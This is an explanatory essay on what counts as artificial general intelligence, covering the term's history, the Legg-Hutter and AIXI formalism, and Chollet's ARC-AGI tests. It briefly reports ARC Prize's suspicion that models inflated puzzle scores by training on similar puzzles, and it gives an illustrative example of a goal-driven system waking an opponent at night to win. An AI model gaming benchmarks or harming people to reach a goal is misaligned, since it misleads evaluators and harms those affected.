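# What separates artificial general intelligence from narrow AI, and how general abilities would change the world

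## Narrow and general systems, and where the term AGI came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can handle a wide and open-ended range of tasks, including tasks its makers did not plan for, well enough to pass some threshold. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, a system built for one task or a small family of tasks. Several large companies have made AGI their stated goal. People disagree about where the threshold lies, and disagree more deeply about what kind of ability it should measure.

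That disagreement was evident when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang did not explain what he meant, and his stake in OpenAI's success is a reason to ask, though it doesn't make him wrong.

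Brockman came a little closer to a definition. The Next Web links his remark to OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". Yet at the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he guessed only that Astra, or the model before or after it, would cross "most people's AGI threshold". OpenAI's phrase also doesn't specify a test. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, which humans it refers to, what the system is supposed to be smarter at, and with what tools.

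On 10 September the AGI Society, a researchers' association with its own conference and journal, tried to supply what the two executives had left out. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. A machine passes Alan Turing's imitation game if a judge who converses with it in writing cannot tell it from a person. To pass the Lovelace Test, a system must create something that its designers cannot explain from the system's design. The coffee test, usually credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. More recently, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

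Astra's impressive scores covered only part of this list. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. The Society had no Astra results for the imitation game or the Lovelace Test, so it relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. Nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other proposed dimensions. The Society summarized the field by saying that "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI."

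A company can own several systems that together do remarkable things, even if no single system can do them all. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model had produced the proposed proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it.

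### Breadth, level and autonomy

A pocket calculator multiplies better than any human being and can do almost nothing else. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have played a game of draughts. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was no use at chess. (DeepMind later found one training method that worked for both games, but it trained a separate network for each. A general method can turn out narrow systems.)

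Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that developers train first to predict text, and then usually to follow instructions and solve problems. Early LLMs did most things badly, but unlike narrow systems, they could attempt a translation, a poem or a sum without being built for any of these in particular. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* uses the calculator and the early LLM to show that a system's level of ability and its generality are separate dimensions. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, written early in 2026, classifies a chess program that plays terribly as narrow and weak, Deep Blue as narrow and strong, and GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, as perhaps general and weak, whereas AGI would be general and strong.

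An LLM could also be called narrow, since predicting the next word is a single task. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, accepts that premise. But he argues, as Musser reports, that a model cannot master this task without learning a great deal about the world, after which the set of things one can ask of it "becomes open-ended". On that ground he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI was already here. Joscha Bach, another researcher long associated with the term, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first. Both could be right about the facts, since Agüera y Arcas is describing what the models can do and Bach is describing how much data they needed to learn it.

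AI systems differ by degree in both the breadth and the level of their abilities, so Todd accepts that any line between AGI and other AI is arbitrary, but he draws it at the human level. He argues that AI with a narrower range than ours remains a tool that makes people more productive, whereas AI that could do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce, or even a new species. Ben Goertzel, one of the people who launched the term AGI, calls the human level "an arbitrary point", because nothing suggests that intelligence stops there. The two positions are compatible, because Goertzel is talking about intelligence itself, while Todd chose his line because of how he expects the world to change once machines cross it. That forecast needs separate evidence.

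Autonomy, the extent to which a system acts without a person starting, steering or checking each step, is another separate property. A thermostat runs unattended for years but does one thing, while an LLM in a chat window responds on nearly any subject but only when prompted. In practice, autonomy is linked to level of performance, because how long one can leave a system alone depends on how often one can accept failure. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Astra could work independently for about 12 hours if it had to succeed half the time, and for about 70 minutes if it had to succeed 80% of the time.

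Definitions of AGI differ on whether it must be autonomous. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a well-known series of AI tests, defines AGI by the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and does not mention autonomy.

### The model and the system around it

Most claims about AI rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. The score usually depends on more than the model, because models increasingly work as agents, taking a sequence of actions toward a goal and observing the results as they go. To work this way, a model needs a harness, which is the software around it that supplies its tools, memory and instructions.

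The harness can greatly affect a model's score. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The first harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The second also preserves OpenAI's hidden record of the model's reasoning from one request to the next, so the model doesn't have to redo much of that reasoning between moves.

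Which number to use depends on the question. A comparison between Astra and a competitor's model should use the same harness for both, while a test of what a customer could do with Astra should use whatever harness suits it best. Comparisons with people are difficult for the same reason, since human ability also depends on equipment. In a further trial, Astra could write and run its own code. ARC Prize warned that those results reflected the model and its tools combined, because the human volunteers had worked without a code interpreter or even a scratch pad.

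More software can also hurt performance. Brockman told Stratechery that written guides OpenAI's staff had painstakingly built up over the year, to show models how to do things correctly, now made Astra perform worse.

People often argue that AGI is already here because the raw intelligence exists and only the scaffolding is missing. Todd replies that some of the gaps look like gaps in raw skill, and that if nobody has built the right scaffolding yet, nobody has AGI yet. This seems right as a reply to that argument, but it is less reassuring about how soon AGI could arrive, since people can sometimes improve scaffolding much faster than they can train a new model.

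### Where the term came from

The goal of building machines with general intelligence is older than the term AGI. The researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to work on "artificial intelligence" hoped to reproduce human intelligence as a whole. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight."

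The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which the physicist Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, prepared for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. The abstract pairs "assembler-based nanotechnology and artificial general intelligence" as technologies whose consequences went far beyond what the Pentagon was planning for. Hardly anyone noticed the term, by which Gubrud meant AI that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and would be usable more or less anywhere in industry or the military that now needs a human mind.

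A few years later a different group came up with the same term. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that around the turn of the century some researchers felt projects like Deep Blue had turned the field toward mastering single tasks, and they wanted to return to its original goal. Some of them were putting together a book, edited by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. According to Huxiu, the group rejected "Real AI" as a title, and nobody much liked "Synthetic Intelligence". Then Shane Legg, who had recently finished a master's degree and would later co-found DeepMind, suggested by email that a book about machines with general abilities should say that in its title. The group settled on the name in 2002. Legg recalls the group asking, roughly, who Gubrud was when he said in an online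 discussion around 2005 that he had used the term in 1997. The others checked and found that he had.

The book *Artificial General Intelligence* came out in 2007. In its preface, Goertzel and Pennachin called for systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, able to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and to learn to solve new ones unknown to them at their creation. The term had two meanings almost from the start, because Gubrud was concerned with where such a machine could replace a person rather than how it copes with problems it has never met.

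Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI when the term AGI was new, told Scientific American that it served as "a pejorative" because people used it to divide her colleagues into those pursuing the real thing and those wasting their time. She added that some of the supposedly lesser work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped advance machine intelligence.

Since then the meaning of AGI has changed twice. First, Mitchell says, common definitions dropped physical tasks because robots kept struggling with things like laundry and doorknobs. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Second, people began using the term for more capable machines. The pioneers had a separate name, artificial superintelligence, for machines far beyond us, and they expected it to come after AGI. Agüera y Arcas told Musser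 that many people who now use "AGI" really mean superintelligence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has nearly stopped using the older term. Information Age reports him calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and saying that his colleagues talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". A system could therefore meet the definition in the 2007 preface and still fall short of what most people who use the term today expect.

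Legal and commercial arrangements have nevertheless depended on the word. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once had provisions triggered by the arrival of AGI, but the companies have since replaced that trigger with a fixed term. Pei Wang, a computer scientist who took part in the original naming discussions, told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all of the term's definitions.

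### What each definition counts

Much of the confusion about AGI arises because definitions measure different things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) groups the leading definitions by what they count as the achievement, then tests one claim against them all: that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim succeeded under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on a full profile of human mental abilities and those based on learning efficiency. Under economic definitions the answer was undetermined, for lack of evidence that the systems were replacing labour. The individual verdicts deserve some caution because one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, but the broader point doesn't depend on them, since definitions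 that measure different things will sometimes give different verdicts on the same system.

Aguilera Briones concludes that further evidence about what AI can do may never end the dispute. Huxiu, by contrast, argues that the dispute itself proves AGI has not arrived, since it should end once a system really qualifies as AGI. That inference is hasty, because people could keep disagreeing long after a system met one definition if it failed another. Still, Huxiu's argument has some merit, because a system that met every serious definition would leave very little to argue about.

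The most important definitions of AGI are based on four different things: reaching goals across many environments, learning new skills quickly, matching human mental abilities, and doing human work. A system could pass a test of work and fail a test of learning, or the reverse. One that has memorised every procedure in an accounting firm might do most of the firm's work but be unable to learn anything new. Another might learn any unfamiliar game within minutes but do the accounts badly.

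## The view that general intelligence is achieving goals in many environments

Shane Legg, whose email gave AGI its name, also co-wrote a formal definition of intelligence that researchers still use. He and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter surveyed some 70 informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they condensed what they found into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

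The definition doesn't refer to human senses, language or brains, so in principle it can place a fly, a person and a learning program on one scale. It also captures Deep Blue's narrowness. Legg and Hutter observe that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be formidable, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

To express their definition mathematically, Legg and Hutter used the framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. An agent acts, its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the cycle repeats. The agent's only built-in aim is to collect reward, but the reward can depend on winning a game, solving a puzzle or almost anything else. Legg and Hutter used rewards instead of stating goals in words because many agents have no language, which is also why people train dogs with treats.

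### The formula

The resulting score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Σ means "add up".
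- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A trillion random coin flips almost certainly have no short program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
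- Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers just as well and gives 58 next, but the expected answer on an intelligence test is 10. An agent that expects simple patterns does well on average under these weights.

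Some researchers reject this step. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, disagrees with the appeal to Occam's razor. But the formula needs some unequal weighting, because the "No Free Lunch" theorem says that no method beats any other when averaged equally over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter correctly reply to critics who cite the theorem that it doesn't apply to their formula, since its weights are unequal. This also means that the formula's results depend heavily on the weights.

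### Three environments

Suppose there were only three environments, with K = 3, 5 and 8. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/256.

| Agent | Score where K = 3 (weight 0.125) | Score where K = 5 (weight 0.031) | Score where K = 8 (weight 0.004) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General agent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.096 |
| Specialist in the second environment | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.031 |
| Specialist in the simplest environment | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

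The general agent beats the first specialist but loses to the second, which can do only one thing. The simplest environment carries 78% of the weight in this example, so the general agent would have to score more than 0.78 in every environment to win. If all three environments counted equally, it would win by 1.8 to 1.0. The measure therefore rewards success in simple environments first, rather than breadth itself. Breadth still helps because the rest of the weight is spread over many other environments.

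Using only three environments exaggerates the problem, since the full sum contains infinitely many more in which the specialist would fail. But complex environments have extremely small weights. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, its weight would be about 10^(−301), and mastering chess would make no visible difference to the total. Legg and Hutter accept that Deep Blue therefore ranks below a crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward so far. They also suspect that people might not score very highly, because so much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from our own senses.

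One could object that a measure that gives chess almost no weight does not capture what people care about. The best reply is that an agent good at many complex tasks is usually good at them because of abilities that also help with simple ones. As a second reply, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its authors, suggests that one could restrict the set to tasks of present and future human interest, or merely give such tasks more weight. With a strict restriction, the theory would lose many of its mathematical guarantees.

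### AIXI, the ideal agent

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, and the measure grew out of that work. His agent, AIXI, does not know which environment it is in. At every step it goes through the same procedure:

1. It considers every program that could be producing its environment and gives each a starting probability according to its length, so that a program one bit longer starts out half as likely.
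2. It checks each program against everything it has observed so far, raising the probability of those that predicted the record well and dropping those that the record contradicts.
3. For every plan it could follow, it works out the reward that each remaining program predicts, and averages these rewards using the probabilities from step 2.
4. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest average, observes the result and begins again.

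A game from Legg and Hutter shows how the predicting half works. A player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and, if right, keeps the coins, which are worth a dollar together. In this example, only two programs could be running the game: one with fair coins and another, three bits longer, in which both coins always land heads. Because the fair program is three bits shorter, it is eight times as likely at the start. Guessing one head then earns 44 cents on average, and guessing two heads earns 33. If both coins land heads on the first toss, the odds in favour of the fair program fall from 8 to 1 to 2 to 1, because that result was certain under the rigged program but had only a one-in-four chance under the fair one. Two heads is now the better guess, earning 50 cents on average against 33 for one head.

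That game needs no planning, because guesses don't affect the coins. In another of their examples, the agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. It can rest there for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. An agent that predicts perfectly but looks only one step ahead will rest forever. If it looks two steps ahead, it finds that climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much reward as resting twice.

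Prediction and planning together could produce general competence. An agent needs prediction to know where its actions lead and planning to choose among the results, and neither procedure is specific to one environment. AIXI also needs no separate instruction to explore, because a plan's expected reward already includes the benefit of trying something new when that is likely to reveal a better source of reward.

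Genewein and colleagues explain that no agent can earn more than AIXI on average over all the environments with these weights. AIXI still does not do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who pays the player $10 for each "yes" but will shoot the player for answering "yes" in the thirteenth round. "Yes" is still the intelligent answer in that round, because nothing in the first twelve suggested the danger.

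They also describe training a huge model to predict text as a limited approximation of AIXI's predictor that improves with scale. Following AIXI's design would then mean adding explicit planning, though they don't settle how far today's agents already do this. They warn against comparing AIXI directly with a trained LLM, because AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no experience. Its proper counterpart is an LLM's architecture and training method, before the model has seen any data.

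### Efficient cross-domain optimisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of advanced AI, proposed a related view without a formula. He starts from optimisation power, the ability to steer the world toward preferred outcomes. In an October 2008 post, summarised in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, he argues that intelligence is this power divided by the resources a system needs, or by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into building it. Evolution ranks low by this standard because it took so long to produce its impressive results.

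*General intelligence*, an encyclopedia-style entry on GreaterWrong, illustrates the "cross-domain" part with AlphaGo, which steered the board toward a win using only legal Go moves. A general system with the same goal might learn that its opponent, Lee Sedol, was human, that people play worse when tired, and that a phone call can wake them. It might then call him in the middle of the night. To find that plan, it would need to understand telephones, sleep and people. Three separate systems, each specializing in one of these subjects, would not find it unless something connected them.

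The argument that this ability explains human dominance rests mainly on a comparison with chimpanzees. According to GreaterWrong, human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet people are far better at shipbuilding, metalwork, swordfighting and launching space probes. Humans didn't evolve a separate instinct for any of these tasks, whereas bees evolved one for building hives and beavers evolved one for building dams. Since people are unlikely to be better at all of these tasks for unrelated reasons, the tasks probably share a great deal of underlying mental work that humans do better.

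In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gives another argument from human ancestry. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in ability apparently did not require ever more evolution. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

The comparison with chimpanzees is good evidence that people have some general ability that chimpanzees lack. It's weaker evidence that this ability accounts for most of the gap, because no individual could build a space probe from nothing. Genewein and colleagues note that education, textbooks and technology all make people more capable, and a species that can pass on what it learns will pull ahead even if its members' brains stay the same. A defender of Yudkowsky's view could answer that a species needs considerable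 general ability before it can build up knowledge in this way.

### Complex goals and scarce resources

Ben Goertzel's definition, "Achieving complex goals in complex environments", is worded almost the same as Legg and Hutter's, but it emphasises complex environments, while their measure gives more weight to simple ones. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) describes Goertzel's version as more practical and closer to the real world, a quality it says AIXI somewhat loses by being all-encompassing. Legg and Hutter doubted that the disagreement was serious, because Goertzel had claimed that an AI system he was developing could, with enough resources, do arbitrarily well on the ranking from which they derived their measure.

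In 2019, Pei Wang defined intelligence as the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources", a wording that *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes. AIXI would fall outside this definition rather than count as a perfect intelligence, because it can examine every program and every plan and never has to decide what to attend to.

Legg and Hutter call adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". The limits are superfluous if every real system has limited resources anyway, and wrong if some future kind of computer escaped today's limits, because it would be odd to call such astonishing machines unintelligent. They add that a rat with human-level learning and problem-solving would not be more intelligent than a human just because it had a smaller brain.

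The rat is a better objection to Yudkowsky's definition than to Wang's. If intelligence is power divided by resources, as Yudkowsky proposes, the rat should rank above the human. Wang's definition doesn't imply this, because it requires a system to cope with scarce resources but doesn't divide its performance by the resources it uses. Legg and Hutter's first argument doesn't quite refute Wang either. Even if every real system faces scarcity, a theory that leaves scarcity out may explain little about how real systems think.

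The philosopher Kenny Easwaran raises a related doubt in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He thinks Legg and Hutter have made the best case for universal intelligence, but he isn't convinced that universality carries over from computation to intelligence. A universal computer can run any other machine's program, but usually much more slowly, and someone has to give it the program first. If intelligence includes acting in time, or if the program contains most of the intelligence, a universal computer may not be very intelligent.

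Legg and Hutter's measure accounts for one kind of efficiency, because an agent that learns from few observations starts collecting reward sooner and so scores higher. François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, objects that developers can increase a system's skill by giving it more data. A version of this objection applies to Legg and Hutter's measure, which depends only on behaviour. They say they would not care if a successful agent turned out to be a gigantic table of stored answers.

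### From a definition to a test

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence, because no general procedure can find K. Proving that a program is the shortest one requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those keep running with no way to tell whether they will ever stop. AIXI has the same problem. It also cannot fully represent itself or other agents like it, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory addresses this second problem.

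Legg and Hutter defend their measure as a definition, which need not also be a practical test. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no regularity, even though no one can check for every possible regularity. If mathematicians defined randomness by a fixed list of checks instead, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. The comparison is fair, but anyone who wants to measure a real system still has to devise a practical test.

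The obvious approach is to sample environments and replace K with a computable quantity, such as one that counts a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo had already done something similar for number and letter puzzles in the late 1990s. His C-Test has test-takers continue sequences such as a, d, g, j (the next letter is m) and rates each puzzle by a computable kind of complexity. People's results on it looked reasonable. Legg and Hutter objected that the test-taker only watches a pattern.

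Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe later proposed an anytime intelligence test that addresses this complaint. According to the AGI Society, software generates interactive environments and scores the agent on how well it adapts to them. The test is designed for agents of very different speeds and abilities. "Anytime" means that the examiner can stop the test at any point and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) simplifies the task in another way, observing that the same formula still works as a measure over a restricted set of environments.

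These approximations at least partly address the complaint that the measure is useless in practice. But whoever builds such a test must still decide how to generate the environments, which again raises the question of how to weight them.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, a "reference machine" serves as the language. Any such machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter therefore expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But each added bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of ten bits changes the weight about a thousandfold. In the example above, a different machine might give the first environment K = 5 and the second K = 3. The two specialists would then swap scores,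 and the one that had scored lowest would beat the general agent.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the problem has no limit. They take an arbitrary rule of behaviour and construct an environment that looks ordinary as long as the agent follows the rule. If the agent departs from the rule even once, it receives zero reward forever. They choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so AIXI assigns it a high probability from the start.

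AIXI can never discover that the threat is empty, because the special environment and the ordinary one produce identical observations while it obeys, and disobeying looks too dangerous to try. It breaks the rule only if it expects almost no reward from obeying. Suppose the task is to predict a series of bits, and following the rule predicts every third one correctly. AIXI would keep following the rule and earn a third of the available reward, while random guessing would earn half.

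So an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on another. For any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, there is also a machine on which it scores close to the maximum. Leike and AIXI's inventor, Hutter, conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. This undercuts the 2007 claim that AIXI performs optimally wherever a general agent could.

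They describe their rigged machines as unnatural, so the proof does not show that ordinary choices give silly rankings. But no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could insist on a machine that needs only a short program to imitate some standard one, but then someone has to choose the standard. The rigged machines can also be close to ordinary ones. If the agent is to break the rule only when it expects less than a thousandth of the possible reward, the rigged machine needs just ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one.

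Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources, so that the starting assumptions matter less. This works well for a system that learns from data other people have gathered, but it helps less when an agent must gather its own data and avoids the actions that would correct it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends giving AIXI an extra tendency to explore. Leike and Hutter had also considered this, and found that exploring thoroughly enough to guarantee that it eventually learns to act well may require an agent to try things it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

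### Where the reward comes from

AIXI can work out what earns reward, so it can handle goals that no one has spelled out, but it cannot decide that something else would be more worth doing. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that rewards do not come from the universe itself, and that people interpret experiences as good or bad internally, as with the pain of touching something hot. They nevertheless kept the reward outside the agent, because an agent in full control of its own reward could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that monitors the environment and rewards the agent accordingly.

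*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) removes the reward signal. The environment produces only observations, and AIXI maximises a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible history of actions and observations. This allows many more kinds of goal, subject to some mathematical conditions. Somebody still has to write the utility function, so the theory continues to describe how well an agent pursues its goals, not how it acquires them. This is a gap only if a general system must form its own goals, which many people who use the term AGI do not require.

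## The view that general intelligence is learning new skills efficiently

Legg and Hutter's measure depends only on what an agent achieves, not on how it acquired its abilities. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that how a system acquires a skill matters more than the skill itself. Developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a task by supplying unlimited training data or building in their own knowledge of the task. A high score then reflects the data and knowledge they supplied, and is a poor guide to how the system would handle a task nobody had prepared it for.

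This problem hardly arises with people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. A chess program, however, may have gained its skill in a way that is useless for anything else. Chollet concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to learn new skills across a broad range of problems.

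He therefore treats intelligence as the rate at which a system turns the knowledge it starts with and the experience it gains into skill at tasks it could not fully prepare for. The more skill it gets from the same knowledge and experience, the more intelligent it is.

### Chollet's formula

In simplified form, the measure is

I = average of ω × θ × G / (P + E), taken over every task in the scope

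- The scope is the set of tasks on which one wants to compare systems, such as tasks that matter to people.
- θ (theta) is the skill the system reaches on a task, and ω (omega) is the value one places on that skill.
- P stands for priors, the share of a solution that the system already contains before it starts to learn.
- E stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system receives while learning.
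- G is the generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1. It is the share of the solution that someone would still have to supply, given the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that handles all its practice examples.

Chollet illustrates generalisation with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", which fails when the next point, −0.1, turns out to be true. A learner that had kept both examples and copied the nearer one would have got it right. (AIXI has some protection against this mistake, because it keeps longer programs in play instead of betting everything on the shortest.)

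Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar board game and both reach a skill of 0.8. For both, G is 0.5, P is 0.1 and ω is 1. The first learns what it needs in a few rounds, so its E is 0.4. The second needs to see the same information many times, and its E is 1.9 because information it fails to absorb counts again each time it reappears. The first system scores 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the second scores 0.8 × 0.5 / 2.0 = 0.2. By Chollet's measure, the first is four times as intelligent on this task, even though both would get the same result on a test of playing strength.

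A third system, whose makers had programmed in a complete winning strategy, would score zero however well it played, because it would have nothing left to generalise. Some people will find that score absurd. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. The zero is easier to defend as a measure of generality, because ready-made skills, however many, cover only what the system's makers foresaw. But few users would care that a system had learned nothing if it could already do everything anyone would ever ask of it.

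Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. He wanted a measure that would guide research, and he set aside other kinds of efficiency, such as how much computing power or energy a system uses.

### The puzzles

Like universal intelligence, this measure depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Chollet designed a practical test to go with it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. To keep comparisons between people and machines fair, its puzzles assume only knowledge that some psychologists think people are born with: that objects persist and cannot pass through one another, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry. The puzzles avoid words, arrows and anything else a person has to be taught.

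Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A simple puzzle might show a closed blue ring that turns yellow inside and a ring with a gap that stays the same. Given a new grid of odd shapes, the test-taker should fill the closed ones with yellow and leave the rest alone. Puzzles in the second generation, ARC-AGI-2, combine several rules or make one rule depend on another. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people spend about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first set and about 300 seconds on one from the second. Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, which runs the tests.

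For years the puzzles worked as he intended. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the first set by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. LLMs that answered immediately did poorly, however large they were. Progress came with models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. When ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, scores were low again, and that year's winning competition entry scored only 24%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first set and 95.8% on the second.

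Some of that skill may have come from training on huge numbers of similar puzzles, as Chollet described in 2019. The puzzles have checkable answers, so a developer can have a model invent new ones, solve them, and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model the puzzles as grids of numbers, with instructions that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the colours ARC assigns to those numbers.

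### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or how to win. Apart from instructions on how to reply, the official prompt for models contained only "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win".

In the game labelled cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. A player has to discover both effects, work out that the picture in the top left corner is a target to copy, and then turn the container the right way before each dip. ARC Prize describes four abilities that such a game tests:

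- exploration, because the player learns nothing without acting
- modelling, which means turning what happened into rules that predict what will happen next
- goal-setting, which here means working out what counts as winning
- planning a sequence of actions, and changing the plan when something unexpected happens.

The third is a narrow kind of goal-setting, since the designers have already fixed the goal and the player has to infer it.

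To make it harder for models to gain skill through training on similar games, ARC Prize published only 25 of the games and withheld the other 110, which it made harder and deliberately different from the published ones. It scores commercial models on 55 of the withheld games.

ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing 486 members of the public in San Francisco, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it on their first encounter. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

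A system's score on a level is the ratio of human actions to its own, squared. If people need 10 actions and the system needs 20, it scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the time a system spends thinking between moves doesn't affect its score. Later levels carry more weight, so a system that finishes only the first three levels of a five-level game can score no more than 40%. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on the previous year, the foundation said it hoped that counting actions would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn.

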